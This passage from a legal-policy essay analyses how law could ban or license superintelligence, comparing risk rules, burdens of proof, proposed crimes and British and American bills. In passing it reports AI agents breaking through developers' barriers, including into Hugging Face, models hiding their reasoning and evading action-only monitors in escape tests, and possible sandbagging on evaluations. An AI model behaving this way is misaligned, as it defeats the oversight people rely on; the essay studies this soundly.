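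The formula can still give a clear answer when the risk is large. Company B's 5% risk is too high unless the loss is worth less than $400 trillion, or about four years of the world's output. But if the risk were one in 10,000, the plan would be acceptable to someone who counted only people now alive and unacceptable to someone who also counted future generations.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, uses a version of this rule. Independent evaluators would check whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The definition doesn't put a value on either. The bill uses much the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, so an evaluator who followed it literally would have to give no weight to a peaceful but permanent loss of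 control, as in the last row of the table.

### Precaution

Lawyers often turn to the precautionary principle when they cannot quantify a danger. In its strongest form, the principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone proves it safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that almost any choice might cause serious harm, including the choice to regulate. The principle would then forbid a ban on superintelligence as well as the technology itself, because a ban might leave people defenceless against a pandemic or let a less careful country build superintelligence first.

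Sunstein proposed narrower versions in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). For catastrophic harm, the mildest version only requires regulators not to ignore a disaster just because it is unlikely. Under a stronger one, they pay more than the expected loss to avoid it, as people do when they insure a house. The most demanding version applies when nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators then choose the option whose worst result is least bad, a rule known as maximin.

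Maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible results, doesn't favor either building superintelligence or banning it, because the worst result of each is extinction. People could go extinct under a ban, for example, in an engineered pandemic that a superintelligence would have stopped. To break the tie, people have to ask which extinction is more likely, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

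The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin makes sense only if people also care little about gaining more than the safest option guarantees. A healthy person in a rich country might feel that way about the gains from superintelligence, but someone with a fatal disease probably would not.

Sunstein argues that when harm would be irreversible, regulators should accept some loss to keep their options open. This argument from option value is less vulnerable to the objection than maximin is, because a legislature can repeal a ban. It supports a temporary ban over either a permanent one or none.

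### Acting without a precise probability

The philosopher Henry Shue, who writes about climate change, proposed a test that requires only a rough idea of the odds. Once a danger passes some minimum likelihood, people should ignore its exact probability if three conditions hold:

- The possible loss is massive.
- People understand the mechanism that would cause it, and the conditions for that mechanism to operate are accumulating.
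- Preventing it would not cost too much, given the size of the loss and the other things people need to spend money on.

McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, bases a proposed international crime on this test. The crime, which she calls "postericide", would cover intentional or reckless conduct that could bring humanity close to extinction. She points out that people can often tell that an action has made something more likely without knowing by how much. For example, a court can see that a landlord who removes the smoke alarms from a block of flats has made a fatal fire more likely, even without a percentage.

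A permanent loss of human control would surely be a massive loss, but it is harder to establish how it would happen. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century how carbon dioxide traps heat, and anyone can look up how much is in the air. McKinnon put AI and particle accelerator accidents in a different category from climate change because people had far less evidence and theory about how those catastrophes would happen.

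The evidence about AI has improved a lot since 2017. AI agents have got around their developers' barriers, and METR has measured faster progress at a company that uses AI to do its research, so some of the conditions seem to be accumulating. But nobody has seen the later steps, in which AI systems successfully resist everyone who tries to stop them. People can observe the mechanism of gradual disempowerment at every stage, although they disagree about whether it would remove human control completely.

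Whether prevention gives up too much depends on how broad the ban is and how long it lasts. Going without superintelligence for a few years might well be justified, but a permanent ban on all advanced AI would be much harder to defend.

Shue's test suits a legislature better than the cost-benefit formula because it focuses the argument on things people can investigate. Its weakness is that Shue doesn't specify the minimum likelihood it requires. The phrase "substantial risk" in the British draft doesn't specify one either.

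### Limits for nuclear plants and for AI

Engineers put numbers on rare disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark is less than a one in 10,000 chance each year of serious damage to a reactor's core. British safety regulators consider it intolerable for an industrial site to have more than a one in 5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people or more. The Dutch have used a stricter guideline for large accidents. It limits the chance of 100 deaths to one in 10 million a year, and the limit becomes 100 times smaller each time the number of deaths grows tenfold.

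Nobody designed these limits for the death of all 8.2 billion people. If the British limit were tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, it would allow a risk of one in 820 billion a year. The Dutch guideline would allow one in 67 sextillion. No developer could show that a system met either limit, so a regulator who extended these rules to superintelligence would in effect ban it.

A limit on the risk of destroying the world has a precedent. The physicist Arthur Compton, who oversaw some of the research on the first atomic bomb, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, urged AI companies to calculate the chance that people would lose control of a superintelligence before building one. He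 called this chance the "Compton constant". Company B's 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit.

Nuclear engineers can calculate such small numbers because they know how often pumps, valves and generators fail. They work out which combinations of failures would melt the core and multiply the probabilities. AI developers have no such failure rates to start from, and even the nuclear estimates can be too optimistic. The world's nuclear power stations have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one meltdown for every 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark.

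### How small risks accumulate

Even a small risk adds up if people keep taking it. *The Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year. As McKinnon notes, that is a 9.5% chance over a century.

It also adds up across companies. If n companies each run a yearly risk p for t years, the chance of at least one disaster is

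1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

With five companies, a 1% yearly risk for each and ten years, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%. The formula assumes that the risks are independent, so one company's failure in a given year doesn't affect the chance of another failure that year or the next. That is doubtful, since the companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff. At the other extreme, if all five shared the same flaws and always failed together, there would be only ten separate risks instead of 50.

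| Yearly risk for each company | Disaster within ten years, if the companies' risks are independent | Disaster within ten years, if all five fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 0.001% |

The yearly risk might also fall as researchers learn how to make AI safe, or rise as the systems become more capable.

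A regulator therefore needs a limit for the whole industry. If the public would tolerate a 1% chance of disaster over ten years, five companies could each run a risk of about one in 5,000 a year. If five more joined them, each company's allowance would have to halve. Regulators already divide up a limited total this way when they issue fishing or pollution permits.

### What experts estimate

Many people ask experts to estimate p because it can't be looked up. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 1,300 of them estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and their median answer was 5%. About 660 others answered a narrower question about the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their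 median answer was 10%.

Those medians are the wrong way round. A disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI, so it cannot be more likely than all the kinds together. Different people answered the two questions, but the more probable explanation is that the wording made them think of different things. A defence lawyer could use this inconsistency to challenge either figure in court.

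The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts debated for months with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%. The superforecasters' was 0.38%, and the debate barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them, but both groups thought it unlikely that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

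These figures also predate the break-ins and measurements of 2026. Executives' more recent estimates are vaguer. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction, a dictatorship or something milder.

The surveys are good evidence that many informed people think the risk is far above Compton's limit, but they are not a reliable way to determine whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%.

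### Why no method gives a reliable probability

American federal judges can ask whether anyone has tested an expert witness's method, how often it produces errors, and whether others in the field accept it. No method of estimating the risk of losing control of a superintelligence would do well on these questions, because there are no past cases to count and nobody can check the forecasts until it is too late.

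Testing the system itself would be better, but showing that a failure is rare takes a huge number of tests. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in n tries, a developer needs about 3n tries without one, or about three million for a risk of one in a million. The tests must also resemble real use, but if the system could actually take over the world during a test, a failure would cause the disaster.

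AI systems can also behave differently when they suspect that someone is testing them. Developers have partly relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works through a problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this is becoming less useful. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told them to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

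The evidence could get worse just as the risk grows. A clean test result is much less reassuring when it comes from a model that can hide its reasoning than from one that hides nothing.

A developer might offer a mathematical argument instead. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in 2010 why such arguments rarely justify tiny probabilities. Suppose a company's proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but the proof has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake or relying on a false assumption. If the chance of disaster is 1% when the proof is flawed, the overall risk is about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the company's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the proof is wrong.

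### The Large Hadron Collider in court

In 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider until more safety studies were done, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether that could happen. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost of the collider, which is on the border of France and Switzerland, so an American law on environmental studies did not apply.

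The appeals court also avoided ruling on the physics. It found the fear too speculative and held that an order against the American government would not have stopped the collider. The collider had already been running for months when the court ruled.

The courts reached the right result without needing to assess the evidence. Physicists had much better evidence than AI developers, who have no natural record of superintelligence to draw on. Cosmic rays with as much energy as the particles in the collider have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, and CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, calculated that they had already produced the equivalent of about a million such experiments on this planet.

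A person who sued Company B would probably lose in the same way. The claimant would need to show a credible threat to get a hearing, and most of the evidence of that threat would be inside the company. The law professor Eric Johnson argued in 2009 that judges who cannot assess the science can still examine the people who did it, for example by asking whether the experts' careers depend on the project or whether anyone independent has checked the work. That would help with AI, but the judge would have to let the case go ahead first.

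A legislature can solve part of this problem by letting a regulator act without anyone having to prove a personal injury. It still has to decide who wins when neither side can prove its case.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this weak, the result often depends on which side has the burden of proof, because uncertainty counts against that side.

The most demanding proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Sanders and Casar's bill would ban it without such conditions. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence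 to police the industry.

Three other bills in Congress would give the government power to block dangerous models without banning superintelligence as such. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally, and would require models to meet government safety standards. Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act is the least strict, with no binding federal safety standards.

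Under the July version of that act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model, including its development and internal use, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the company asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order.

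Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, requires more of the government. Officials would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before they could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to the government or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

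Anthropic has some reason to distrust officials, since it spent part of 2026 in disputes with the government over export controls and military work. But it also warns about losing control of AI, and under the rule it drafted, a court that recognised this danger would still have to let the model go ahead if the danger was not yet imminent.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would bar developers from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests, which would give Congress evidence for a permanent system of oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

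### The same evidence under each rule

Suppose Company B has built a model that it considers a superintelligence and wants to release it. The company estimates the risk at 5% and saw no attempt to escape in its tests. An outside evaluator has confirmed those results but cannot rule out that the model knew it was being tested, and puts the risk between 0.5% and 20%. Nobody expects a disaster in the next few weeks.

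| Rule | What someone has to show | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Only that the model is a superintelligence | The company must stop |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientists agree that it is safe, and the public supports it | The company must stop |
| MONITOR Act | The company has approval to release it | The company must wait until the regulator is satisfied |
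| SAFE AI Act | The model meets the government's safety standards | It depends on the standards, but a 5% risk should fail any sensible one |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The government can justify a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | The government can prove such a risk in court | The company can probably go ahead |
| Hawley's bill | The company has taken part in testing | The company can go ahead |
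| An ordinary lawsuit | The claimant faces a credible threat of harm | The company can probably go ahead |

The result under the July version of the FRONTIER Act is unclear because the Act defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. The Secretary could argue that Company B's model poses such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. The company would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant, since every existing risk is present. Congress could settle the argument by specifying whether the risk or the harm has to be imminent.

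A test that requires imminent harm is a poor fit for loss of control. A fire inspector can close a nightclub for blocked exits before there is any smoke. With a superintelligence, the first clear sign that people are losing control might come too late for them to regain it. OpenAI was slow to understand its agents' message board, even though those agents were not trying to take over the world. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also want an emergency power for "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That power makes sense only as a backup to safety standards.

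### Why the company should carry the burden

Yampolskiy and Hunt argue that companies should have to show their products are safe, rather than the public having to show they are dangerous. One good reason is that the company has the evidence. It can run the tests, read the model's records and question the engineers. METR could study Anthropic's internal data only because Anthropic allowed it to. If the government had to prove danger, a company would benefit from keeping that evidence from the government.

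If a regulator wrongly grants a licence and people permanently lose control, nobody will be able to reverse the decision. After a wrongful refusal, the company can return with better evidence, though people may die in the meantime who would have lived.

The main objection to making companies prove safety is that no company can show its system will never do anything terrible, so officials who dislike AI could refuse every application. Yampolskiy and Hunt make this problem worse by saying that "only probabilistic confidence" is not acceptable when the stakes are so high. Nobody has more than that about anything in engineering, including bridges. Since Yampolskiy and Hunt also think control is impossible, a conditional ban on their terms would be permanent.

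Companies can meet a burden of proof without certainty. Since 1962, American drug companies have had to show that a medicine is both reasonably safe and effective. Regulators approve dozens of new medicines every year, although none is free of risk. Drug companies start with a few volunteers and move to larger trials if nothing goes wrong. A developer cannot test a superintelligence on just a few volunteers, because an escape would affect everyone. But the developer could increase a system's abilities in small steps and show after each one that people still have control.

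The SAFE AI Act would allow something like this. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it forbid full automation. These requirements might do more to produce reliable evidence than any single test of a finished system. But most of the act's measures would not apply for 18 months, and two of the largest AI companies have research plans that could move faster than that.

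When the company must prove its case also matters. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and Company C could automate its research with a model it never releases. A rule meant to prevent a permanent loss of control should therefore require approval before a company trains a system likely to be a superintelligence, and again before anyone uses it. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would cover Company C's use of its model, but not the training.

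### Who should judge the proof

The American government already approves some models informally. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and got permission for a broad launch in July 2026. Hashim and colleagues regard the MONITOR Act as a formal version of this practice. A White House group called the SI Force has also told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

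Informal approval puts the burden on the company without telling it what to prove. Officials can favour a company they like or delay one that has annoyed them, and outsiders can't tell whether safety affected the decision. A statute should therefore state the standard, require written reasons and allow an appeal. The court could then decide whether the regulator acted reasonably without making its own estimate of the risk of losing control.

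Companies should not write the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups made this point in a September letter asking the Senate for binding government rules. If companies wrote the standard, Company B could promise to keep its risk below 10% and pass its own test.

"Scientific consensus" also needs a definition. If every expert had to agree, a single sceptic could keep the ban in place forever. A majority vote could be dominated by people who stand to profit, since AI companies employ many of the leading researchers. A statute could instead name a panel, exclude anyone with a financial interest, and require perhaps three-quarters of its members to agree that the risk is below a stated limit before the ban is lifted. The limit would be partly arbitrary, like a speed limit, but Compton's three in a million is at least a defensible starting point. The ban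 would stay if the panel could not estimate the risk well enough to tell whether it was below the limit.

A panel of scientists can report how likely people are to lose control, but voters or their representatives should decide whether the benefits are worth that risk. The condition of public support should therefore require a vote in the legislature before a regulator can lift the ban on superintelligence, even if every scientist on the panel is satisfied.

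Licensing lets the law put the burden of proof on companies while avoiding most of the conflict with the presumption of innocence, which normally requires prosecutors to prove every part of a crime. Driving without a licence is an offence, and the prosecutor does not have to show that the driver was dangerous. Similarly, a prosecutor who charged Company B with building a superintelligence without permission would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did so, but not that the chance of disaster was 5%.

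## How the offence could be worded

A statute that bans or licenses superintelligence has to define the term clearly enough for a jury to apply it and for a company to know in advance whether it would break the law. Lawmakers could instead make it a crime to endanger humanity, whatever the technology. Legal scholars worked on that idea long before anyone drafted a bill on superintelligence.

### Postericide

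McKinnon defines postericide as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Humanity is near extinction when an "extinction mechanism" is operating, meaning a process that would rapidly kill off the world's population if it continued. People commit postericide by starting such a process or by making an existing one worse. Population size alone does not determine whether extinction is near. Our ancestors may once have numbered as few as 2,000 to 5,000, and a disease could have wiped them out, but an equally small population would not be close to extinction if a benign AI reliably managed its reproduction and surroundings.

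In one of McKinnon's examples, the world's largest fossil fuel company develops a way to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Governments come to rely on it while they slowly give up fossil fuels. Then the company collapses in a financial crash, the cooling stops, and the world warms by 7°C or more.

McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving. A prosecutor does not have to show that a drunk driver nearly hit someone, only that the driver was over the legal blood alcohol limit. Similarly, a court would ask whether the defendant's conduct was of a type that creates or worsens an extinction mechanism.

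She thinks the crime belongs in international law because it would threaten the security of people everywhere for generations. She draws on a theory that international courts may step in when a state fails to protect its citizens' basic rights, much as outsiders may step in when parents mistreat a child. She also uses Duff's view that a criminal trial calls wrongdoers to account before a community they belong to. For postericide, that community is humanity, including people not yet born.

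The crime would be new, because existing international crimes require intent and none consists of creating a danger. McKinnon expects the offenders to be mainly states and multinational companies, but international courts try only individuals, so prosecutors would have to charge ministers or executives. The International Criminal Court would also have trouble prosecuting people at most leading AI developers, because neither the United States nor China is a member.

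### Omnicide and ecocide

During the Cold War, the philosopher John Somerville used the word "omnicide" for the killing of all human beings in a nuclear war. No treaty defines it as a crime. People usually take the term to require an intention to kill everyone, as genocide requires an intention to destroy a group. An apocalyptic cult might have that intention, but no AI company does. Even Company A, which wants AI successors to run the world, may be happy for people to live on in retirement.

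Ecocide has a looser test. In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed it as a fifth international crime. Under their definition, a person commits ecocide by acting unlawfully or wantonly while knowing that the act is substantially likely to cause severe environmental damage that is also either widespread or long-term. An act is wanton if the person recklessly disregards damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. A dam that floods a valley but supplies electricity to millions of people might therefore be lawful.

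Parts of this definition would suit a permanent loss of human control, such as the rule that irreversible damage counts as long-term. But if lawmakers replaced "the environment" with "people's control over their future", Company B would have two good defences. It could argue that a 5% chance is not a substantial likelihood, and that no damage is clearly excessive compared with the end of disease and poverty. The court would then have to weigh those benefits against a loss that nobody knows how to measure. Company C would have an even simpler defence, because it has never estimated the risk and so does not know that disaster is likely.

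A licensing law would remove part of this difficulty. The panel's definition covers acts that are unlawful or wanton, and an unlicensed project would already be unlawful, so a court would not have to weigh its benefits.

### A loss of control that kills nobody

None of these three crimes covers a future in which people permanently lose control but everyone survives. Under McKinnon's definition, the small population that depends on a benign AI is not close to extinction, although it may have no say in anything important.

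McKinnon recognises that a tyrannical world government could damage human security much as extinction would, but she treats near extinction as a distinct case that deserves its own law. Her reasoning could support a second crime of imposing such a tyranny, since some definitions of human security include living in a society that respects basic rights. It would be harder to extend to putting a benevolent AI in control, because the legal philosopher Larry May, whose theory McKinnon partly adopts, thinks that states' failure to protect life and subsistence can justify international intervention but that violations of the right to political participation cannot.

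International law already protects self-government to some extent. When Germany invaded Denmark in April 1940, the Danish government surrendered within hours, and very few people died. The Nuremberg tribunal still held that the invasion was an act of aggressive war. The modern crime of aggression protects a state's political independence as well as its people's lives. It covers only leaders who use a state's armed force against another state, so it would not apply to an AI company. But it shows that an act can be an international crime without causing mass death.

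Lawmakers could therefore rewrite postericide to forbid intentional or reckless conduct fit to remove humanity's control permanently. Company A would be guilty. Company B might be, if a court decided that its 5% risk was unjustified. Company D probably would not be, because its contribution to gradual disempowerment is small. McKinnon similarly does not blame ordinary people for the greenhouse gases they have emitted in their daily lives since about 1750, even though those emissions add up to a serious danger.

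A prosecutor would still have to prove the danger, which is very hard for a system that nobody has built. The British and American bills avoid much of this problem by banning a technology.

### How the two bills define superintelligence

Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI write the British bill, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP introduce a bill with little more than a title, so the text Parliament prints could differ in places from ControlAI's draft.

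The American bill changed between its announcement on 3 September and its introduction on 23 September. The later version covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, but not those that only match them, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also ban systems powerful enough to disempower humanity, and a system needs to meet only one of the two tests to be banned.

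| Text | Test of ability | Test of power |
|---|---|---|
| American summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| American bill, 23 September | Exceeds people in most domains or tasks | Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
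| British draft | None | Can seriously damage the UK's security by defeating, replacing or getting round the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police |

The two approaches can give opposite results. A system might design drugs, prove theorems and write novels better than anyone alive, but have no access to the outside world and no skill at hacking or persuasion. The American test of ability would ban it, but the British draft might allow it. The British draft would ban an AI cyberweapon that can shut down police and army networks but cannot write a sentence, although hardly anyone would call it a superintelligence.

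The British approach is closer to what people are worried about, because they could lose control to a system that overpowers their institutions even if it is bad at other things, such as writing novels. But ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* lists too few institutions. It names the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, but not Parliament, the courts or the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A system that made MPs and judges irrelevant while ministers stayed in charge might not count.

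A test of power is also hard to apply before it is too late, because nobody can safely check whether a system could defeat the British army by letting it try. Prosecutors would have to rely on experts who extrapolated from smaller tests, and the defence would call experts who disagreed.

### Counting tasks

A test of ability is easier to carry out, but the result can depend on how someone counts the tasks. Suppose an AI system beats people at 60 tasks out of 100, and 45 of those 60 are different kinds of programming. It wins at most tasks, so it is a superintelligence. If a court counted those 45 as a single domain, there would be 56 domains and the system would win in only 16 of them, or 29%, which would make it legal.

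The result also depends on which people the system has to beat. Today's best models already outperform the average person at many desk tasks, so if "human cognitive performance" means average performance, the American ban might cover products that millions of people use. If it means the performance of the best expert in each field, the ban would start to apply much later.

Courts object to uncertainty in criminal laws. In 2005 the House of Lords restated the principle that people must be able to know what a law forbids before they act. In 2015 the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical crime of each kind and guess how dangerous it was. The court had no objection to laws that depend on whether someone's actual conduct created a substantial risk.

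A ban on superintelligence can meet these standards if a regulator publishes the tests in advance. The US Department of Labor already keeps a database that describes the work done in more than 900 occupations. A regulator could choose tasks from a similar database, weight each occupation, and compare AI systems with experienced workers. Developers might train their models to do badly on the tests. The summary of 3 September addresses this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level.

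### What the British draft forbids

ControlAI's draft makes it a crime to intentionally do anything designed to develop a superintelligence or help someone else develop one. The draft also makes it a crime to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Deploying or operating a superintelligence is a separate offence.

Company B would be guilty of the intentional offence. It could not defend itself by showing that it wanted to benefit people, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as part of research for another purpose. B might argue that its system could not damage Britain's security because B would keep it under control. That argument should fail because the definition concerns what a system's capabilities would let it do, but the word "can" leaves some room for the argument.

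To prove the reckless offence, a prosecutor has to show that there was a substantial risk and that the defendant either failed to consider it properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. This offence covers Company C. The court also has to consider what precautions a company took, but it counts only those that prevent a superintelligence from existing. Even an excellent containment system would not count, because it only manages the dangers of a superintelligence.

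The draft also regulates three kinds of precursor. One kind, "precursor resources", consists of measurable inputs that are essential for developing a superintelligence, and ministers would have to include computing power. The government would monitor these resources rather than ban them, and could require suppliers to record who receives them, how much each recipient gets and, if the supplier knows, what the recipient uses them for.

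The other two kinds face tighter limits. "Precursor skills" are abilities that suggest an AI system is getting close to superintelligence. Ministers would have to include four of them in regulations:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- obtaining or controlling money
- designing or acquiring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

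A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it without meaningful human direction.

"Precursor accelerants" are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only one that ministers would have to include is automated AI research, in which AI systems shape the aims or methods of the work without a person having specified or approved those aims or methods before each major stage. Intentionally pursuing it would be a crime with the same penalties as building a superintelligence.

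Company C could avoid this offence by having a manager approve each stage. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills, but it has no such rule for automated research. C might therefore avoid the offence even if the manager approved 300 research plans a day without reading them. C could still be guilty of recklessness, but Parliament should also require the approver to understand the plan.

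### Who else the British draft would affect

The draft treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop a superintelligence. Suppose a security firm in London trains an AI system to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that the firm can repair the weaknesses. The firm has intentionally improved a precursor skill, and its good purpose is no defence. A hedge fund could have the same problem if it trained a program to trade shares without supervision and the program earned enough to buy its own computing power.

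A court might avoid such results by pointing out that a precursor skill must also indicate closeness to superintelligence. But nobody facing a possible life sentence should have to rely on a judge reading the law generously.

The rule on recklessness could affect many more developers. The draft presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's work is materially connected with a significant improvement in a precursor skill. Models that get better at programming usually get better at hacking too, so a company that released a better general-purpose model could start its trial with one part of the offence presumed against it. The draft does not make clear whether the company could rebut that presumption, though it does let defendants offer evidence against a separate presumption of recklessness that applies when they break the official safety rules.

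Safety researchers could also break this law. To find out how dangerous a model is, evaluators often train it or give it tools to bring out its full hacking ability, and the draft has no exemption for this. The draft also binds the Crown, so the government's own AI Security Institute would face the same risk. Binding the Crown is important because it stops the state from building the superintelligence it forbids companies to build, but Parliament should add an exemption for supervised testing.

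Ministers could add further skills and accelerants by regulation, with Parliament's approval. British ministers can ban new drugs in much the same way, which is a precedent for letting them widen the scope of serious crimes. This power would help the law keep up with the technology, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject such regulations, not amend them.

The draft also contains mistakes that would matter in court. The clause that sets the penalty for automated research refers to a subsection that does not exist. The fine meant for companies that ignore the official precautions instead applies to breaches of the subsection that requires the minister to review those precautions. Parliamentary clerks and lawyers would probably correct both mistakes.

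The government has refused to support Sobel's bill, but it may be open to a more limited law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. A ban on the most dangerous systems, without the bill's clauses on precursors, would fit that description better.

### British penalties

An individual who commits one of the draft's main offences could go to prison for life. A company could receive a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of £100 billion, the maximum would be £10 billion. If that company continued the offence, the court could fine it up to a further 5% of its average daily turnover for each day, or about £14 million a day.

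These fines would have much less effect on a start-up that had no sales yet. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, at $32 billion. The maximum fine for a company with no turnover would be £18 million, less than 0.1% of that value. A fine based on a company's value or on the money it had raised would have more effect.

The court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and the computers used to build it, and normally order their destruction. This may be the most useful penalty, because a fine alone would leave the company with a superintelligence.

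Employees could also be guilty, because the draft treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to a company's offence as having committed it. To avoid conviction, they would have to show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that they might be contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer would find it hard to show all three, although the judge would have to consider the engineer's seniority and role when sentencing. It would be fairer to reserve prison for the people who made the decisions and those who knowingly helped them.

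### What the American bill forbids

The American bill would permanently ban developing or deploying a superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan describes as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which many AI companies bought in 2023 and 2024, could perform that many operations in a month. The European Union uses the same number to decide which models need extra safety checks, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher.

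The number is easy to apply, because developers know how many operations they have used. But it measures the computing used in training rather than the model's ability, so any fixed number would need regular revision as methods improve. If the computing needed for the same results fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a model trained with about 4 × 10^23 operations would be as capable as one at the limit today, and the pause would not apply to it.

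The pause would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, in effect a licence, from the department. But the bill apparently sets no date by which the pause must end, so a Congress that refused to fund the department could keep it going indefinitely. A deadline after which the pause would lapse unless Congress voted to extend it would prevent that.

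Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for that. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which means the government would dissolve them. Dissolution might suit a start-up that exists only to build superintelligence. It would be a strange punishment for Google, because it would also close or break up search, maps and email services that had nothing to do with the crime. The British approach of destroying the illegal system seems more proportionate.

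### Precursor traits and today's AI

The most controversial part of the bill is its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason, the bill defines these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. One is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Nobody could develop, fund, deploy or possess a system with any of them, and a company's internal use would count as deployment.

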